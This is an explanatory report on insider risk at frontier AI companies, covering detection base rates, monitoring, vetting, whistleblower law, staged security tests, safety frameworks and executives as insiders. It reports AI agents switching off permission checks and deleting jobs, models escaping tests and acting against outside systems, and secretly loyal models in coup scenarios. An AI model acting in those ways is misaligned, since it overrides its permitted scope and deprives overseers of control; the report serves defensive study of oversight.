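The clues to an insider case are usually spread across several departments. For example, IT has the access logs, human resources knows about a dispute, and a manager has noticed odd working hours. An insider-risk team puts the clues together, decides which cases to investigate, and brings in lawyers or the police if necessary.

OpenAI has such a team. Its job is to keep proprietary information such as model weights from reaching outsiders, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which summarises a 2025 report by The Information. OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed some members of the team, and said it had to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals made the team stronger. New members may bring skills the old ones lacked, but they need time to learn what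 normal behaviour looks like at the company.

After a recorder was found in its conference room in 2026, OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and where it came from, and had identified the employee who planted it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI did not name the insider-risk team or explain what the models did. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted. The company then added one, which filmed Alfozan's return, according to the FBI.

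The AI helped only after staff had found the recorder. Alfozan's alleged questions to a workplace tool about where the meeting rooms were look suspicious in hindsight, but new employees routinely ask such questions.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company with 10,000 staff, one of whom is a rogue insider, uses a detector that catches 90% of rogues and wrongly flags 1% of honest employees. On average the detector flags 0.9 rogues and about 100 honest employees, so only about 1 flagged person in 110 is a rogue. A manager who hears that the detector is "99% accurate" may wrongly assume that nearly everyone it flags is guilty.

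| Detector | Rogues caught, on average | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are rogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of honest staff | 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| Catches 50%, flags 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | 1 in 21 |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Two independent checks, each catching 90% and flagging 1% | 0.81 | 1 | 1 in 2.2 |

Two checks work far better than one if they are independent, but they rarely are. For example, a researcher with a deadline may work late and download a lot of data, setting off both checks. The checks should therefore use different kinds of evidence, such as network logs and a conversation with the person's manager.

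Checking fewer people produces fewer false alarms but doesn't make each alarm more likely to be right. If the company runs the first detector only on the 500 people with access to the weights, it flags about five honest people instead of 100. But if those 500 are no more likely than other staff to turn, there is only a 5% chance that the rogue is among them, so the chance that a flagged person is a rogue is still only one in 112. The company benefits because it can investigate five people properly.

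In 2003, the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for polygraphs, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for failing someone would reduce the false alarms to about 40, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

False alarms also use up investigators' time. If the detector runs every month and each flag takes eight hours to resolve, the company needs about five full-time investigators. Nearly all their cases will involve innocent employees, and after a year they may start closing cases without investigating them, much as approvers stop reading routine requests.

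A company should therefore respond to a flag by asking questions first. An investigator can often find out discreetly whether a manager assigned the unusual work, before anyone suspends the employee or tells their colleagues. It also helps to monitor for dangerous acts instead of trying to predict who is dangerous. Few people have an honest reason to copy a model's complete weights to an unknown machine, so an alert about that is much more likely to indicate a real threat than one about an employee's mood or travel.

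### The effect on research and trust

Monitoring can do harm even when no one is accused of anything. A 2023 review by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it slightly increased stress. Chase Thiel and colleagues found in a survey and an experiment that monitored workers broke more rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own behaviour. These studies suggest that a company can't assume monitoring is harmless, but they concern ordinary jobs and minor rule-breaking, so they don't show that it makes anyone steal a model.

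AI researchers also have unusually good job options elsewhere. A company that records every keystroke when a rival doesn't will lose some of its best staff and their knowledge. Those who stay may stop discussing half-formed ideas in writing, or avoid looking at other teams' work in case it seems suspicious. Martin and Mercer note that high trust benefits an organisation in many ways besides security.

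Restricting detailed logging to the weights and large training runs limits this harm. The company should also not monitor private messages. It should tell staff what it records, because people who know about the logging may be less tempted to misuse their access.

### Suspicion by nationality

Foreign governments recruit people, and some can pressure employees by threatening their relatives at home. This is a real risk that security teams need to consider, but known espionage rates are far too low to justify excluding whole groups.

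Exclusion would also deprive American institutions of a large share of their leading AI researchers. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of those researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States.

Suspicion can do serious damage even when it doesn't lead to exclusion. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in solitary confinement after prosecutors charged him with 59 counts in 1999. He had copied nuclear weapons data against the rules, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling it. Prosecutors dropped the other counts, and the judge apologised to him. The Department of Justice's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, also led to failed cases against academics. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published by Yu Xie and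 colleagues in 2023, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States. People who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to answer, but the figure is high enough to worry an employer who depends on such researchers.

Suspicion can also weaken security. When a foreign official approaches an employee, often nobody else at the company knows. Employees who could lose their project or visa by reporting the approach may keep quiet, which makes them easier to blackmail. A better policy is to apply the same checks to everyone in the same job and to promise help to anyone who reports an approach, including help for threatened relatives where possible.

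### Should the government vet AI staff?

A government can search intelligence files when it screens an applicant, but a private company can't, so it may not know that the applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only government-run security could protect the most advanced AI from hostile states. He expected it to involve security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Yudkowsky had also wanted screening comparable to a government clearance. Anthropic made a narrower request in 2025, asking the White House to speed up clearances for industry staff so that intelligence agencies could share warnings with AI companies.

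Others object to extending government controls over scientists. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2019 that universities should deal with foreign influence mainly through rules on disclosure and research integrity, and advised against new restrictions on basic research. Its argument is weaker for an AI company, which already keeps its research secret. Scientists may also resist the vetting itself. In the 2000s, 28 employees of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sued over background checks that included questions about drug treatment and requests for open-ended comments from acquaintances. They said their work wasn't sensitive and the questions invaded their privacy. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2011.

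Security clearances also pose practical problems. The United States generally gives them only to citizens, which would rule out many of the researchers MacroPolo counted. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and an AI company may have doubled in size by the time its first applicants receive theirs.

Clearances would also give politicians power over who may work on AI. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne. If AI researchers needed clearances, a government could remove a critic from the field in the same way.

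The case for vetting is strongest for the few people who can access the weights or approve major training runs. A company with 30,000 staff could ask the government to check 300 of them, with a right of appeal and an exception process for foreign citizens. This would use the intelligence files where they matter most. The company would still need other controls, since Ames had a clearance throughout his nine years as a spy.

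### Why dissent is a security measure

Employees are often the first to notice that a safeguard doesn't work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. AsiaOne reports that other staff had taken their security concerns to the board. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition was so intense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its programme is working.

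A good channel for objections may also prevent some rogue acts. An employee who believes the company is being reckless has less reason to leak a model or sabotage a training run if somebody with authority will listen and explain the decision. This won't stop a thief who wants money, and some people will act anyway if their objections are rejected.

Secrecy rules can stop employees from using these channels. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.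 They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

A whistleblower can also look like a thief to whoever is monitoring staff, because both may read documents outside their own project, keep copies and contact people outside the company. Aschenbrenner says he sent OpenAI's board a memo about poor security, and that the company later dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. He says the document contained nothing sensitive. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like this, and other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

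Staff complaints should go to people who don't report to the managers being complained about, and the insider-risk team shouldn't be able to read the complaints or see who made them. Even an anonymous complaint may identify its author if only four people knew the facts in it. Compartmentalisation makes this more likely, because fewer people know each secret.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

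California's SB 53 has given whistleblowers at AI companies specific protections since January 2026. Large AI developers must run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They must also remind staff of their rights every year.

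The main proposal before the US Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would forbid employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting people for making protected reports.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill |
| Who can report | All employees for violations of SB 53; only "covered employees" for catastrophic risks that break no law | Current and former employees and contractors |
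| Danger that qualifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
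| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay |

California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition ambiguous and notes that the law applies only to employment contracts under California law, so it doesn't protect an engineer in London who works for a California AI company. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* confirms that employees who aren't covered keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law, but only for reporting violations.

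Suppose an engineer discovers that 400 people can secretly copy an unreleased model. There may be no law against that, and the engineer's job may have nothing to do with safety incidents. Under SB 53, the engineer would probably have to show that the company had broken the law, for example by misdescribing its own precautions. The federal bill suits this case much better because it covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that people would need only to act in good faith and would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

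Congress had not passed the bill when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill, so the amendment was probably the best chance of getting a vote on the protections. A separate House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the final version overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, employees could have less protection than they do now.

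AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to forbid confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage protected reports. US financial regulators already have such a rule. AIWI also wants the bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. That would help an employee whose managers and regulators had ignored a warning, but the law should protect only the warning, not the release of model weights or instructions for stealing them.

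## Checking that the controls work, and what companies and laws require

Directors, regulators and auditors who have to judge a company's defences can't wait for a whistleblower to reveal that a control has failed. They can't rely on written policies either, because a policy that limits access to the weights reads the same whether 20 people can copy the model or 400. They will learn more from a few numbers, such as how many people can copy the model, and from seeing what happens when somebody tries to break the rules.

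### Five numbers to ask for

Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can use an internal model, retrain it or access its weights. They also want a count of people who can use versions with weaker safety filters. An assessor should also ask how many people can read the weights without anyone else's agreement.

| Ask for | Good answer | Bad sign |
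|---|---|---|
| People who can read the weights alone | None, including administrators | The number comes from a policy, not from the systems |
| Largest run one person can start | Less than the approval threshold, and nothing that changes the best models | The figure leaves out borrowed chips or the person's agents |
| Time from a staged violation to its detection | Much shorter than the violation takes | Somebody noticed by luck |
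| Share of approvals refused | Nearly all deliberately bad requests | No refusals in thousands of requests |
| Exceptions granted | Few, each with an owner and an end date | Old exceptions that nobody can explain |

The company should work out the first number from the permissions its systems enforce. A round number produced within an hour is probably a guess. The count must include the people who manage the backups, encryption keys and approval software.

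Detection times are of little use until the assessor compares them with how long the forbidden act takes. At 100 megabits per second, copying out a 1-terabyte model takes 22 hours. A training run of 10^23 operations takes about 28 hours on 1,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. A company that needs 24 hours to notice either one would have about four hours left to stop the training run, but the model would already have been copied.

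The share of approval requests refused is the easiest number to misread. If approvers refused none of last month's 2,000 requests, the requests may all have been good, or the approvers may have stopped reading them. The security team can find out by mixing in some requests that should be refused. If it adds 50 over three months and approvers refuse 45, they missed 10% of them, although with so few test requests the true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

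Companies can also measure detection times from past incidents, even those that involved no rogue insider. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises several that Anthropic disclosed. In one, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

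In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. An assessor who heard only about the 90 minutes would greatly overestimate how well the controls had worked.

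Other failures lasted longer. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for eleven months for all traffic from the outside firms that rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. In April 2026, a Claude model acted against outside systems during a test, and nobody noticed for about three months. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

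Assessors should also ask how much activity the monitoring covers. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If the 0.2% is a random sample, the monitor has an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 suspicious requests, and an 86% chance of checking at least one of 1,000. The monitor must then flag the request, and a person must act on the alert.

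### Staging a violation

The best way to measure how well a lab detects rogue insiders is to authorize a trusted employee to attempt a forbidden act. Banks and nuclear plants already run similar exercises. EU law requires the most important financial firms to undergo realistic simulated attacks at least every three years, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants about as often.

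At an AI company, a board member or an executive outside the security department should authorise the exercise in writing. The document should name the employee, the act, the dates and the person who can call it off. Only a few people should know about the exercise. The employee then tries the agreed act, such as copying a file out of the network, starting an unapproved training job or getting a colleague to approve a poorly justified request.

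The file should be as large as the real model but contain random numbers, and the training job should use an old model with a label that makes the systems treat it as the best one. That way, nothing leaks even if the testers succeed completely. A second person should watch throughout, because a real thief could otherwise use the exercise as an excuse. The testers should never offer bribes or try to turn colleagues against the company, because the exercise is meant to test the controls, not anyone's loyalty.

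The company passes the test if a control blocks the act and alerts somebody, or if staff notice and stop it before the damage would have become irreversible. In either case, investigators must then identify the employee, find everything else that person touched and preserve the evidence. If a control blocks the act but nobody follows up, the company passes only in part, because a real insider could keep trying. If a colleague catches the act only by happening to look over the employee's shoulder, the company should record a failure for its monitoring.

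Some staff will suspect a drill and relax. They should treat every alert as real until the person in charge of the exercise confirms that it is a drill.

Advance warning can make the results of a security test worthless. In 2003 guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge did surprisingly well against a mock attack. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that two of them had seen computer simulations of the attackers' plans beforehand. A fair test can expose serious failures. In 2015 undercover testers carried banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

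Catching a few staged violations is weak evidence that the controls work. If a company catches all ten that it stages, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such acts, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 30, the limit falls to 9.5%, and with 60 it falls to just under 5%. To run enough tests, a company could hold two or three elaborate exercises a year and many small ones, such as the fake approval requests. These figures apply only to acts like the ones the company staged. A spy with a government's help may behave differently, which is why Delaney and colleagues recommend security tests that include insiders working with a foreign intelligence service.

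Some companies have planned exercises like these. In October 2024, on a page it still maintains, Anthropic (2026) described plans to set out fake model weights as bait, regularly search its offices for listening devices and hire outside testers to simulate insider attacks. The plans weren't binding, and Anthropic hasn't published how often its testers succeed. It shouldn't publish the details, because they would help a real insider, but it could share them with a regulator in confidence.

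### What the companies promise about insiders

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's has the strictest recommendation on insiders and the clearest exclusion.

Anthropic introduced the exclusion in May 2025, about a week before it first adopted its ASL-3 security standard. An earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The company thought people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried about sabotage by AI systems, which doesn't generally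 depend on stolen weights.

That reasoning is fairly convincing for weapons. It doesn't address an employee who uses the company's own chips to start unauthorised self-improvement, since that requires neither theft nor a disloyal AI.

The exclusion still stands, but Anthropic's reason for it has changed. In 2025 it considered this protection unnecessary. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left them out again in its August report and added that no leading AI developer could yet stop them. The newer reason is more worrying, though Anthropic deserves credit for stating it publicly.

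Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

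Beyond that point, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and security at about RAND's SL4. But Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. The new version promises delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

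Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. That would help against a lone engineer. But Anthropic still seems far from this goal. According to the August incident report, monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all work on sensitive clusters.

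The threshold may be a poor guide to insider risk. Under a July revision, a model doesn't cross it if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing progress by as much. That makes sense for predicting runaway progress across a whole company, but a rogue employee's power depends on what the agents can do, and they would be just as capable even if the overall pace of progress stayed the same.

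OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, takes a broader view of who might be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues quote its statement that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The framework tracks AI self-improvement as one of its main risks, at two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating for self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI hadn't specified what it would require at Critical. The framework calls for halting further development at Critical until OpenAI specifies those requirements.

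OpenAI's rules are changing quickly. In August 2026, the company tightened permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. It was also preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly, so its approach to insiders depends largely on RAND's definitions. Under those definitions, SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders.

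| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with another in preparation in August 2026 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| Insiders | Excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from its present standard | Says safeguards must withstand malicious insiders | Covers them indirectly, through RAND's levels |
| Security for AI that automates research | About SL4 and controls on the CEO, as advice to the industry; central logging as its own plan | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until it sets a standard | About SL3 if AI greatly speeds up research, SL4 if it fully automates a research team |

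Outsiders can't learn from any of the three frameworks how many people could start a dangerous run today. That number belongs in the confidential reports that Delaney and colleagues propose.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal without developing new practices.

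The companies scored lowest in areas that matter for rogue insiders. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which is how a company checks its own controls. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Protections against losing control of an AI system were badly underdeveloped across the industry.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company that ignores its own framework could still score well, and one that protects its weights carefully could score badly because it publishes almost nothing about it. The ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index, also from December 2025, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Neither rating tested whether an employee could steal a model.

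### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union, California and New York all address insiders, but they mostly require companies to describe their defences and do what they have described.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The underlying duties apply from 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
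| Duty on insiders | Protect against insider threats, including through background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Substantially the same as SB 53 |
| Reporting | Five days for a serious security breach, including stolen weights | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |
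| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's code is the most specific. Signatories must teach staff about insider threats and check their training data for tampering. Delaney and colleagues point out that they must also give the EU's AI Office a description of all their security measures and of how they use each model to develop others. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately, and the code is an accepted way to show that they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

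The code doesn't specify how capable an insider a company must be able to stop. A signatory could run background checks and still be unable to stop a senior engineer working for a foreign government.

SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Their frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording fits the case of a rogue employee, since "modification" could include tampering and unapproved retraining. The frameworks must also address catastrophic risks from the internal use of models. Companies must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months.

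But SB 53 sets no minimum standard of protection. It therefore rewards modest promises, since a company that promises to stop sophisticated insiders and fails may have broken the law, while one that openly excludes them from its framework has probably complied. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework. The largest fine is also small, roughly equal to Anthropic's revenue per employee over eight weeks.

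Another weakness of SB 53's definition of an incident is that stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a company discovered that an engineer had copied a model, it might not have to tell California unless somebody got hurt, whereas the EU's code would require it to report the breach within five days. The earlier report is far more useful, because police have the best chance of recovering a copy before the thief passes it on.

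The 10^26 threshold could also exclude important models, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The law still covers a company that has trained one model above the threshold, but some duties apply only to models that large.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same text as California's SB 53, so it will add less protection than you might expect from a second law. Companies are already combining their responses to the rules. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit both SB 53 and the EU's code.

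### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The two-page accord is the most prominent recent promise, but it isn't a law. It calls for four layers of checks, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

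Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

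This structure is sensible and closely resembles how banks manage risk. It would address the weaknesses in internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found. But the first layer is about dangerous models, and none of the layers specifically mentions employees, so a company could have all four without checking who can copy its weights.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment, but one that misdescribed its safeguards to California could be fined. The accord would help most if the companies used their meetings to agree on tests for insiders and let the outside auditors run them.

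### When the insider runs the company

The controls described so far assume that someone at the company can refuse approval. But a chief executive can dismiss that person, and a security administrator may be able to edit the approval software. An executive who redirected half of a company's chips could also get much further with unauthorised self-improvement than an engineer with 1% of them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains why this danger grows as AI improves. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. If AI systems do the work instead, a few leaders may no longer need anyone else's consent. The report warns of AI workforces that obey only an organisation's leaders, small groups with sole access to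 the strongest models, and secret loyalties, in which somebody trains a model to serve one person's interests while appearing normal. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build.

The report is about seizing control of countries, but the same reasoning applies inside a company. An executive with capable AI agents might need help only from the administrators who control the chips.

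Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train models to refuse such requests from everyone, including company leaders, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want companies to share access to powerful models with several independent groups, so that no small group has a monopoly. This last proposal conflicts with the usual advice to limit access. A company can reduce the conflict by letting more people use and inspect a model through guarded tools while letting very few access its weights.

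Nobody knows how likely such an executive is. The known cases of insider theft at AI companies involve engineers, and xAI never said who rewrote Grok's instructions in May 2025. Executives have more to lose than most employees and attract more attention. They can also give orders that look legitimate, so the known cases would probably understate how often executives are responsible.

The simplest protection is to give executives no technical access that they don't need. A chief executive rarely has a good reason to hold credentials that can access the weights or start a large run. If an executive orders staff to bypass a control, the staff should report it to a named independent director within a day, and the director should be able to block the order. An assessor can ask when someone last refused an executive's request. If nobody at a large company can remember an example, the approvers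 may not feel free to refuse.

Administrators need powerful access, so the company has to divide it. The people who run the approval system shouldn't also run the logs, and neither group should be able to switch off monitoring alone. The separate copy of the logs could go to an outside auditor. Opening an emergency account that overrides everything should require two people, and using it should automatically notify the board. These arrangements slow some repairs, and a small company may not have enough qualified people for them.

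Boards can protect the heads of security and internal audit when they say no. The chief executive should need an independent committee's agreement to dismiss either of them or cut their budgets. American law already gives the independent audit committees of listed companies direct control over hiring and paying the firms that audit their accounts. A similar committee could choose the security auditor instead of the executives under examination.

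At Anthropic, executives still make the main decision. According to Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy approve each risk report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must also approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The trust can also demand an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not done so for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

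Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if executives misled the public. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it. The company reduced the number partly because it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. This is good compartmentalisation, but fewer people can now check what the leaders say.

A board's formal power over executives has limits. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but the staff revolted and he was back as chief executive within five days. A board that might have to stop an executive during a training run should decide in advance who can lock the computing cluster, and check that the administrators would obey its orders.

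Outside auditors can ask questions that employees may be afraid to ask. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). This access lets auditors examine records themselves instead of relying on what managers select. It also makes the auditors insiders, so they need the same limits and logging as everyone else.

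For now, a company can withdraw such access whenever it likes. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would require companies to grant it. Auditors should be able to choose which records to sample and when to stage a violation, and to report directly to the board committee. They should also include the chief executive's accounts in the tests, because few employees would dare to suggest doing so.
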